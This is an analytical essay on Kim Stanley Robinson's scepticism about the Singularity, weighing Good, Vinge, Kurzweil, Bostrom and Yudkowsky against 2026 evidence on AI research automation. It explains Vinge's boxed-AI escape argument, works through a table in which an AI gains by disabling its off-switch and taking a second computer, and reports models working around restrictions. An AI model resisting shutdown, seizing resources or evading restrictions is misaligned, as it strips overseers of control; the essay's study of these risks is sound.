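# Kim Stanley Robinson's rejection of the Singularity and of superintelligence stories

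## The Singularity idea and Robinson's place in science fiction

Kim Stanley Robinson (born 1952) is an American science fiction novelist, best known for his utopian and climate fiction. He made his name with the Mars trilogy (1992–1996), in which settlers spend nearly two centuries making Mars habitable and arguing over how to govern it. *2312* (2012) is set in a Solar System full of human settlements, *Aurora* (2015) follows a starship to Tau Ceti, and *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) follows an international agency that tries to stop global warming. Robinson has a doctorate in English, for which he studied under the Marxist theorist Fredric Jameson. In *What Could Happen If We Did Things Right*, an interview with Paulson about *Aurora*, he described his work as being "about what could happen if we did things right".

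Since at least 2012, Robinson has also said that there will be no technological Singularity, the supposed point at which machines smarter than people drive change so fast that nobody can foresee the future. He has given several reasons, including how little is understood about the human brain and the idea's resemblance to a religion. The strength of those reasons depends greatly on which version of the Singularity he is rejecting, because several writers developed the idea and did not all mean the same thing by it.

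### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good was a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. The worry about thinking machines is a little older than his famous paper: Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing in 1951 expecting machines to outstrip people and at some stage "to take control". Good's contribution was a mechanism. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs like this:

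1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

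The loop in steps 3 and 4 is now called recursive self-improvement, where an AI system makes better AI systems, which make better ones in turn. Good also answered people who saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person when people are cheaper. He thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for about double the cost.

Good's argument depends mostly on step 4, and his word for it, "unquestionably", is too strong. If the first machine needs two years to design its successor, the successor needs one year, the next six months, and so on, then any number of generations can fit within four years. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the design times might instead grow from two years to four and then eight. The loop would still exist, and each machine would still be better than the one before, but there would be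 no explosion. Good showed that the loop is possible, but its speed depends on how quickly the problems get harder compared with how quickly the designers get better, and reasoning alone can't determine that.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess that it would be made of "vast artificial neural circuitry" was better, since the language models of 2026 (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) are artificial neural networks.

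Good later changed his mind about the outcome. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat describes a biographical note that Good wrote for an award in 1998 but that nobody read out at the ceremony. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. Barrat also points out that people who quote the 1965 argument usually leave out its condition that the machine be docile.

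### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its present name. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, sets out four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Only the first route is artificial intelligence in the usual sense, so showing that no machine will ever think would not rule out the last.

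Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by those dates in *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Reason from about 2007, but allowed that the event might not happen at all. He died in 2024, six years before the later date.

Much of the essay argues that people could neither prevent the Singularity nor contain it. Every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans it only hands it to a rival. To show why locking the machine up would fail, Vinge asks his readers to imagine being prisoners whose guards think a million times more slowly than they do, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the guards' time. Sooner or later the prisoner would think of some "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge thinks rules built into the machine's mind would fail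 too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a less restricted competitor. He wrote that the result might be "pretty bad". The physical extinction of humanity was one possibility, and he was not sure it was the most frightening one, given the many uses people have found for animals.

He was also unusually clear about what would prove him wrong. A single neuron might do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off and the Singularity would never happen. In the Reason interview he added that engineers might have the hardware but never work out how to "connect the parts", and he thought most thoughtful scepticism came down to this. Robinson voiced similar doubts about the brain in 2012 and 2013.

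Vinge reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set what they couldn't imagine millions of years in the future, but now even a civilisation spread across the planets seemed to lie beyond the wall, where no human author could follow. Robinson's *2312* is set in such a civilisation, and he fills it with recognisable people who have politics and love affairs. He works as if there were no wall. He told Paulson that science fiction cannot predict what will happen, because too many chance events intervene, but that it can lay out scenarios and show which way things are heading. This approach gives him a professional reason to dislike the Singularity, though that is not evidence for or against his view.

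### Kurzweil's curves

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its widest public. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. His argument rests on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each interval. He gives the example of a man who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than one per cent of his lake. The pads double seven times, multiplying by 128, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Kurzweil held that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

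The evidence for accelerating change varies in quality. The falling price of computation has been measured, and it continued through several changes of technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. The charts that run from the origin of life to the personal computer are weaker evidence, because somebody had to choose the milestones. Kurzweil answered that fifteen separate lists of great events show the same acceleration. But all fifteen have modern authors, who know recent centuries in far more detail than remote ones, so their milestones would cluster towards the present whether or not change had accelerated.

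Kurzweil put the date of the Singularity at 2045. In his questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the date largely to an extrapolation of computer hardware, together with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. He expected the software to come from neuroscience, with effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Kurzweil was right to expect very capable machines in this decade but largely wrong about how people would build them, since the leading AI systems of 2026 did not come from models of the brain.

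Kurzweil differs from Good most in what he hoped to gain. He expected people to merge with their machines until the distinction disappeared. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would repair the body and eventually scan the brain in enough detail to recreate it in a faster medium. Copying a person's mind into a computer so that it lives on there is called mind uploading. People would live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living for ever. He admitted dangers, but when he printed Good's famous paragraph at the head of a section, he stopped just before the proviso about control. His short answer to what would protect people from a pathological AI was "a yet more intelligent AI".

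In September 2026, Kurzweil still expected a turning point around 2029 and the merger by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report. He also thinks that by about 2032 medicine could add a year of healthy life for every year that passes, though Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, notes that most of the research is still at a very early stage. He now sounds closer to Vinge on control. In *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, a BBC Science Focus interview about his 2024 sequel, he described 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI".

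### Four claims under one name

The word Singularity thus covers at least four claims, and a person can accept any of them while doubting the others:

1. Technology will change so fast that people can no longer follow or foresee it.
2. Machines will design better machines, which will design better ones again.
3. Individual people will escape death, through medicine or mind uploading.
4. People will lose control of the machines, and with it control of the future.

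The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity". Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress, the first claim without the second, and thought that without superhuman minds this would produce more riches than anyone could properly absorb. Good's 1965 argument concerns the second claim. It doesn't depend on the third and leaves the fourth open. Kurzweil joins the third claim to the rest, but the connection is loose even in his own timetable, since he expects medicine to outrun ageing some thirteen years before the Singularity. The fourth claim could come true without an intelligence explosion if people gradually handed over armies, markets and laboratories to machines that were merely good enough.

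Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a recent example of the claims coming apart. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026 he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported. In the same conversation he said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that it would need limits on how fast and how far it could go. So Altman expects the first claim, thinks governments can restrain the second, and hopes in that way to avoid the fourth. Vinge would have told him that the limits will not hold. (Among the marvels Altman still placed in the future were nanobots, which Kurzweil had expected to mature in the 2020s.)

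The division matters for Robinson because an objection to one claim may not apply to the others. If the hope of living for ever in a computer is religious, that is a reason to distrust people who promise it, but it doesn't affect whether a machine can design a better machine.

### The argument from risk

The writers most worried about the fourth claim came from the Singularity tradition but dropped much of it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, began from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and their organisation was still called the Singularity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the case its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes about an artificial mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and his argument has two main parts.

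Intelligence and goals can vary independently. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is skill at finding means to ends, and more of it does not by itself produce better ends. A brilliant chess program has no tendency to start caring about its opponent's feelings. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right. Perhaps it would, but it could also know what people call right and not be moved by it, just as a con artist knows what honesty requires and deceives people anyway. This is a claim only about what is possible, not about which goals a real machine is likely to have.

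The other part is instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to seek resources, keep running and resist interference. For example, an AI system's only goal might be to factor as many large numbers as it can in 30 days. It factors 100 a day, and there is a one in five chance that the staff will switch it off at the end of the first day. It can spend one day disabling the switch and another taking over a second computer, which doubles its speed.

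| Plan | Working | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Just do the job | 0.8 × 3,000 + 0.2 × 100 | 2,420 |
| Disable the switch first | 29 × 100 | 2,900 |
| Take the second computer first | 0.8 × 29 × 200 | 4,640 |
| Disable the switch, then take the computer | 28 × 200 | 5,600 |

The last plan ranks highest. The ranking would be the same if the system were counting translated poems or diagnosed patients instead of factored numbers, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what is counted. The system also doesn't need a survival instinct or any ill will towards the staff to rank the plans this way, which is relevant to Robinson's objection that machines have no intentions of their own.

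The example also shows where the argument can fail. If the goal were to factor 50 numbers and stop, the system would finish by the middle of the first day and gain nothing from either trick. If the staff were likely to catch it tampering with the switch, it would also expect to gain less from tampering. Bostrom replies to the first point that even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to continue, since it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded and could always use more resources to check. That seems right for a system that pursues any increase in its probability of success, however small, but it is much less clear that real systems have to be built that way.

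Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried to close this gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing goals into it, so something nobody chose may end up driving that behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. A superintelligence whose goals had drifted similarly would have the reasons Bostrom described to take resources and resist correction, and people would get no second attempt. They conclude that building one with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt.

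Bostrom was less certain, and critics most attack the step from "may be something nobody chose" to "everyone dies". They argue that language models learn from an enormous record of what people value, and that training might give them aims that are decent enough, or too limited to give them a reason to take over the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can predict human values very well without sharing them.

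## 2012 and 2013: brains, machine intention and overconfident forecasts

Robinson was already giving reasons for doubting the Singularity in 2012, two years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. He went on the podcast The Geek's Guide to the Galaxy to talk about *2312*, and Lightspeed printed the interview as *Kim Stanley Robinson*. While discussing hiking, Robinson said he sympathised with people who like to do things with their bodies, and contrasted them with "the virtual reality/singularity crowd" in science fiction. The interviewer had heard that he was a sceptic and asked why.

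Robinson answered that the idea of the Singularity rested on a misunderstanding of brains and computers. He said people underestimate how complex and poorly understood the brain is, and overestimate how much a computer might have "a will or intention". He expected machines to become enormously powerful "search engines and adding machines", but not to advance on their own and leave people behind. He complained about forecasters who declare that the Singularity is coming, but said it was still useful as a metaphor.

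Robinson added two more reasons in a video interview with Adam Ford, posted on YouTube in five short parts. 33rd Square's *Kim Stanley Robinson Discusses Utopia, The Singularity and Transhumanism* (2013) reported it that July, though Ford probably recorded it the previous December at an event called Humanity+, according to the fan site KimStanleyRobinson.info (2013). No transcript seems to exist, and 33rd Square quotes only a few sentences and paraphrases the rest. Robinson said that too many "ifs" would have to come true for a self-improving machine intelligence to appear. Even if one did, he thought, it would probably ignore people. He also made an objection about what people should want, which has no bearing on what machines will be able to do. He found the wish for more human enhancement "a little weird, greedy and ungrateful", since people already have glasses, cars and trains.

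### The brain

Robinson's point about the brain is a good objection to Kurzweil, who expected engineers to get intelligent software by modelling the brain. It is an even better objection to mind uploading, because nobody can copy a mind into a computer without knowing which features of the brain to copy.

The objection works much less well against Good, whose argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, however it works. Natural selection produced the human brain without understanding anything, and engineers don't need a theory of the brain to train a language model. They don't even need a good theory of the model, which is one of Yudkowsky and Soares's worries.

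Vinge's version of the objection, that the brain may do far more computing than researchers assumed, is better. The test is what machines can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. So a machine that is nothing like a brain can do a good deal of work that only brains could do in 2012. Some part of research might still depend on something that brains have and these systems lack, but Robinson didn't say what that would be.

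### Will and intention

In 2012 Robinson said, "I think the intention will always stay with us." Whether he was right depends on what he meant by intention. He could have meant a conscious wish, the authority to decide what a machine is for, or just behaviour that steers towards a result and gets round obstacles.

If he meant conscious wishes, he may well be right that computers have none. But the argument from risk doesn't depend on them, as the number-factoring example showed.

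If he meant authority, the evidence from 2026 mostly supports him so far. OpenAI wrote in its September report that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. GBH's sceptical essay *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) had similarly argued that the intelligence and agency Apple's assistant Siri displays are really those of the people behind it. But people can give authority away, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, evidently doesn't assume that they will stay in charge whatever they do. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki published a warning at the same time as the company's report. Pachocki asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

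Robinson's claim is weakest if he meant it as a claim about behaviour. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, disclosing that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases a model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI acknowledged another incident of "misalignment" the day before it announced its automated research intern.

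None of this shows a machine with purposes of its own. People had given the models their tasks, so in one sense the intention stayed with people, as Robinson said it would, but it didn't determine what the models did. These incidents were small and nobody lost control of anything important. Still, the models looked for ways around restrictions, which a search engine or an adding machine doesn't do.

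### Counting the "ifs"

Robinson didn't list his "ifs" for Ford, at least in the part that 33rd Square printed. A plausible list would have three. AI systems must learn to do AI research without people. The research must keep producing gains, which means it can't get harder faster than the systems improve. And nothing outside the laboratory, such as a chip shortage or a new law, can delay it. If each independently has a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight.

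This looks like a strong argument, but the answer depends heavily on how one does the counting:

- **How finely one cuts.** Split each "if" into three smaller ones, give all nine even odds, and the chance falls to one in 512. Nothing about the world has changed except the length of the list.
- **Whether the "ifs" are connected.** The chance of each has to assume that the earlier ones came true. If AI systems really could do research without people, they might also be good at finding ways to use fewer chips. With chances of 50%, 70% and 70%, the total is about one in four.
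- **Whether there are other routes.** If each of Vinge's four routes had a one in eight chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41%.

A one in eight chance that people lose control of their future is also a serious risk.

Still, Robinson was right to ask how many things have to go right (or wrong), and later critics of the risk writers have asked the same. Kraus (2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and gives a number in the review's title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) fault the same book for offering too little evidence. Evidence is needed here because it can change the odds on a particular "if", which a longer list of ifs can't do. There was almost none in 2013, but there is some now.

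The best evidence for Robinson comes from a test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI system teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computer time, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. This is an early result about a single technique, but the models did poorly at inventing new methods, which a system would have to do to improve itself without people.

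OpenAI published more mixed figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, so OpenAI must think the work is worth a lot despite the failures.

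The evidence against Robinson comes mainly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Early in November it estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This bears on the condition that matters most to Good's argument, that research keeps producing improvements.

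An explosion, however, would require the speed-up itself to keep growing, and a single estimate can't show that it will. If progress only stayed twice as fast, every five years would bring ten years' worth. People are also still part of the loop at both companies. So Robinson has not been proved wrong about machines that "self-evolve", but "too many ifs" was a fairer description in 2013 than it is now, because one of the three ifs is partly satisfied and another shows no clear sign of failing.

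### Machines that ignore people

Robinson supposed, for the sake of argument, that machines might learn to improve themselves. He thought the machines would then probably ignore people and move on, leaving them in their animal state, and he compared this to Arthur C. Clarke's 1953 novel *Childhood's End*.

The comparison is unfortunate. In Clarke's novel, the last generation of human children becomes a single group mind and leaves to join a greater one. The children have nothing against anyone, but they use up the Earth as fuel for their departure while the last man is still on it.

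Writers on AI risk also mostly imagine an indifferent machine. Arc magazine quotes Yudkowsky's best-known sentence on the subject, in which the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* recounts that Bostrom sometimes compares humans with gorillas. Humans dominate the planet and gorillas are close to extinction, although hardly anyone dislikes gorillas.

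An indifferent machine would be harmless if it wanted nothing that people need, or could get what it wanted more easily somewhere else. The second possibility has some merit, because the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A machine that gathered its energy elsewhere in the Solar System could leave the planet alone and lose almost nothing.

But the machine would have to begin on Earth, with the power stations and factories that are already here. During that time people could still switch it off, which would give it a reason to stop them. Leaving the Earth alone would also mean giving up something, though very little. A machine that cared about people even slightly would accept that loss, but a truly indifferent one would have no reason to. So Robinson's scenario could happen, but only if the machine has a little goodwill or its goals happen to take it elsewhere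 before it does much damage.

### Forecasts and fraud

In 2012, Robinson was harshest about what he called "MIT-style" public relations futurology, which he thought was "just lame science fiction". He said that nobody knows what will come true, and that people who claim to know are "instantly putting themselves in the fraud category".

He explained the complaint at more length in a 2016 essay for Scientific American, *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*. He wrote that the futurologist charges $10,000 and tells clients to adjust their business plans, while the science fiction writer charges $10 and says only that something could happen. Robinson also objected to extending curves into the future. When deer reach a new island, their numbers shoot up and then level off as they run out of food. He expected Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller computer chips,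 to be the steep middle part of a similar curve.

Kurzweil is the obvious target of Robinson's remarks. Kushner writes in *When Humans & Machines Merge* that Kurzweil is "very specific" about the date of the Singularity, 2045. But Kurzweil's record is better than Robinson's remarks might suggest. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997, and in 1999 he correctly predicted that drones would be common in war by 2009. He put his own accuracy at 86%, but some independent estimates are much lower.

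The deer example is a good reason not to assume that growth will go on forever, but it doesn't show how to predict when growth will stop. In the standard version of such a curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the available room has been used. Something that has reached 1% of its ceiling is still growing at 99% of its original rate, so its early course gives almost no sign of where the ceiling is, or that there is one. AI might level off at the ability of a mediocre researcher or far above that of the best one, and both would fit Robinson's curve.

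Most of the other writers were more careful than Robinson's description suggests. In 2007 Vinge gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom said that a superintelligence "could threaten" human extinction. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance hasn't declared that it will happen, so Robinson's complaint doesn't apply to them. Their estimate could still be wrong, but showing that would take a different argument.

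Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will "likely" arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows things down. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts because of METR's report and asked readers to point out mistakes, as honest forecasters should. But their headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is much closer to what Robinson was complaining about.

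Yudkowsky and Soares are a harder case. Arc gives Yudkowsky's odds of doom as 99.5% and Soares's as above 95%, so these are not tentative forecasts. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) points out that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But the prediction in their book's title is conditional, and they wrote the book to persuade governments not to build superintelligence.

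*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* applies the philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between technological prediction and prophecy to this subject. A technological prediction describes what will follow if people do a certain thing, so that they can decide whether to do it, while a prophecy describes what will happen whatever they do. Kurzweil's curves are mostly prophecy. Yudkowsky and Soares make a technological prediction with enormous confidence, which may well be excessive, but the Guardian's reviewer notes that a person can be overconfident and a "serial doom-monger" and still be right.

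Robinson's rule that nobody knows what will come true also applies to his own claim that machines are "not going to do the singularity". He did usually say "I think", and he has since softened a similar claim. In a podcast from early 2023, the host, Joel McKinnon, suggested that Robinson was contradicting himself by saying both that science fiction writers can't predict the future and that people will never travel to the stars. Robinson replied that his wife had told him to stop calling it impossible, and that he now calls it extremely difficult and extremely unlikely. He could say the same of the Singularity, but then he would be arguing about probabilities, as Bostrom does.

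### The crash of 2008

Robinson thought the Singularity was a useful way of talking about how things already feel. He said in 2012 that if it was ever going to happen, "it actually happened back in 2008, with the financial crash". In his account, computers, algorithms, laws, habits and traditions had combined into a global system that no one person understood or controlled, and it had backfired on everyone.

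Robinson's remark about the financial system complicates his point about intention. Nobody thinks that the financial system has intentions, yet he said that "it does control the world". If he is right, people can lose control to something that has no will, so computers' lack of will isn't very reassuring. Some writers on AI risk worry about this kind of gradual handover of control.

The comparison has limits. When the banks failed in 2008, governments and central banks lent them money, took some of them over and later rewrote the rules. The rescue was expensive and unfair, but it was possible. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear that a superintelligence would anticipate such an intervention and try to prevent it, and the financial system didn't do that. The crash also had nothing to do with machines designing better machines, so even a good metaphor for 2008 can't settle whether that will happen.

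### Did Robinson answer the risk writers?

Robinson doesn't mention Vinge, Kurzweil, Bostrom or Yudkowsky in the 2012 interview or in what 33rd Square printed of the 2013 one. He comes closest to identifying an opponent in his jibe about MIT.

Robinson did name Vinge in the Scientific American essay, where he traced the Singularity to Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names*. But he treated Vinge as the author of a story and did not discuss the arguments of the 1993 essay, such as the one about the prisoner and the guards. In the same piece he mentioned warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and replied that business leaders and physicists are no better at prediction than anyone else. That is a fair reason not to believe something merely because Hawking said it, but it doesn't address Hawking's reasons.

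Searches up to December 2026 that pair Robinson's name with those of Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky turn up no reply from him to any of them on AI. He may still have given one. He told the Associated Press that he had done more than 600 speaking events since 2020 (Prengaman, 2026, *Kim Stanley Robinson won't read aloud his climate disaster scene*), and a remark at one of those could easily have left no written record.

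## 2015 to 2026: from a substitute for religion to chatbots as mirrors

Robinson's most direct denial of the Singularity came in an interview about *Aurora* with Dave Haeselin for the magazine Public Books. "There will be no Singularity," Robinson said. "We will remain the responsible parties when it comes to history." e-flux's *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history* reprints the interview's passages on AI without a date, but Haeselin calls *Aurora* Robinson's latest novel, so the interview took place between the summer of 2015 and early 2017.

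Haeselin had asked how far AI research had inspired Ship, the starship's AI that narrates most of the novel. Robinson answered that talking computers might one day pass the Turing test, in which a person chats with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a machine, but he thought this "a low bar" because people are easy to fool. He said the computers would still be tools, would not be conscious in the way brains are, and would be badly placed to act in the world. He then remembered that he had just written a novel in which an AI steps in to stop a civil war, and admitted that progress was hard to predict. He said the important thing was that people would still be making history, so they should concentrate on that.

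"Responsible" can mean to blame or in control. The directors of a chemical company are responsible when its factory explodes, although they didn't control the explosion. If people built machines that took over the world, people would be responsible in the first sense, so Robinson's sentence would be true even in the situation that Yudkowsky fears. Robinson presumably meant control as well, since he said that humans "will still be deciding". But his only reason for expecting this was that computers are tools, which has the same problem as his earlier objection about machine intention. His remark works better as advice, because people who believe they can't influence history don't try to. The risk writers who want an international halt would agree with him about that.

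### A substitute for heaven

Robinson's religious argument answered a different question. Characters in *Aurora* treat opponents of interstellar travel as traitors to humanity's reach, and Haeselin asked whether people who doubt AI might face the same charge. Robinson thought so, and explained why his scepticism annoys people. His explanation runs roughly like this:

1. People like to think of human beings as transcendent, as meant for something beyond ordinary life on Earth.
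2. Religion used to satisfy this wish with an afterlife, which many people no longer believe in.
3. The wish then attaches itself to other things. One is the spread of humanity through the galaxy, and another is mind uploading, with its promise of "some kind of immortality".
4. Neither is possible, or at least neither is remotely likely.
5. People who take such stories seriously get hurt or cheated, and the stories offer a false escape from Earth's problems.

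For the last step he mentioned Scientology and the "frozen heads scam", meaning the companies that freeze dead people's heads in the hope that someone will later revive them. He wanted people to distinguish good stories about the future from bad ones, not to abolish them all. His examples of good ones were health for all and sustainable farming.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 4. The first three steps explain why people might believe in star travel or uploading even if both were hopeless, but they give no reason to think that they are. Robinson does have separate reasons. In Barnes & Noble's *A.I., Poetry, and the Generational Divide*, an interview from when *Aurora* was new, he shrank the distance from the Earth to the Sun to one metre. On that scale Tau Ceti, one of the nearest stars, is 800 kilometres away. That is a good argument against star travel, and it doesn't depend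 on anyone wishing for heaven. Against uploading he offered only his older point that it misrepresents what is known about brains.

An expert's motive matters when their word is the main evidence. Suppose a reader gives mind uploading a 10% chance of ever working, and an impartial expert then endorses it. If that expert would endorse a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, the reader's estimate should rise to about 47%. If the expert instead longs to live for ever, and would endorse the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, the estimate should rise only to about 11%. So Robinson is right that wishful experts deserve little trust, but a reader who ignores them should keep the original estimate of 10% rather than lower it to zero.

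Kurzweil had responded to the charge that his ideas were religious ten years earlier, in *The Singularity Is Near*. He quoted the writer George Gilder, who had called his views a substitute vision for people who have lost their faith. Kurzweil conceded a resemblance but denied that he had gone looking for a replacement religion. He said he had begun studying technological trends to time his inventions so that they reached the market when the parts they needed were cheap enough. That may well be true, and it answers Gilder's point about where his views came from. But in an imagined conversation with Bill Gates in the same book, Kurzweil says that people need a new religion, because a main role of the old ones was to make sense of death. That passage strongly supports step 3 of Robinson's argument.

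### Does the charge reach the fear of AI takeover?

Robinson didn't apply the religious argument to AI takeover, and it fits badly there because the thought that a machine will kill everyone doesn't console anyone for the loss of heaven.

One could stretch the argument to cover it. Religions have ends of the world as well as afterlives, and it can be exciting to believe that one lives at the decisive moment of history. Several of the risk writers also started out as enthusiasts. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring the Singularity about as soon as possible, so he might have picked up an exaggerated idea of what machines could do while he was hoping for a paradise, and kept it after he lost that hope. But his change of mind is also evidence against wishful thinking, because he concluded that something he badly wanted would be fatal.

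Robinson's complaint about escape fits Yudkowsky and Soares no better. His main example in recent years has been Mars. He told McKinnon in 2023 that Elon Musk's talk of Mars as an escape hatch is "quite dangerous", because it distracts people from an emergency on the only planet they can live on. Early in 2025 he told John Knych's science fiction reading group that he used to think the Mars plan was a harmless hobby, but now thought it was a symptom of something worse. In the same conversation he said that scientists who expect immortality to be hard "are right". He is objecting to people who promise a way out, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not do. They ask for an international agreement to restrain a profitable industry, which is close to the plot of *The Ministry for the Future*.

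One could still object that worrying about AI takes attention away from the climate. Whether the climate should take priority depends on how likely an AI takeover is, and we can't determine that by calling the Singularity a substitute for religion.

### "I used to scoff at it"

Robinson was less dismissive in two other interviews about *Aurora*. When Paulson asked whether the future of AI excited him, he said, "I used to scoff at it," and called himself "a recent convert" to the idea that AI was interesting. He didn't mean that he now believed in the Singularity, and he said ordinary AI was still mainly a very fast adding machine with no internal states. His new interest was in quantum computers, which can do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. He thought such a machine might match the processing power of a human brain, and that at such speeds it was hard to say what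 consciousness is.

Robinson cautioned that nobody yet knew whether engineers could build quantum computers, or whether the machines would be good at anything beyond special tasks such as factoring very large numbers. He gave Haeselin a similar warning. He had thought that interesting machines would need quantum computing, but the language models of 2026 run on ordinary chips. So in his terms, the systems that now write programs and carry out research tasks are still adding machines.

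The Barnes & Noble interviewer asked whether computers would keep getting better at imitating consciousness until the Turing test no longer mattered. "Maybe," Robinson said. He admitted that he didn't know much about AI and doubted that anybody did, since the words people use for it are so vague. He added that computers might also come to pass the Winograd schema, a test that researchers designed to require common sense. In a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the computer has to work out what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone is no help. Language models were solving about nine in ten of these puzzles by 2019, so Robinson's forecast was sound, and he was right to suspect that the test would prove to be a low bar.

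These remarks make it harder to treat "There will be no Singularity" as a settled technical judgement. Around the time Robinson made this prediction, he told other interviewers that he knew little about the subject and found it more interesting than ever.

### What chatbots have read

By the time Robinson appeared on McKinnon's podcast, Seldon Crisis, in an episode Chartable dates to 28 February 2023, there were real chatbots to discuss. A New York Times journalist had recently had a long conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which talked about stealing nuclear codes and told him it loved him. McKinnon suggested that this was no surprise, since such a program can learn from the many frightening stories people have written about AI, and asked whether human culture had accidentally prompted AI to be dystopian.

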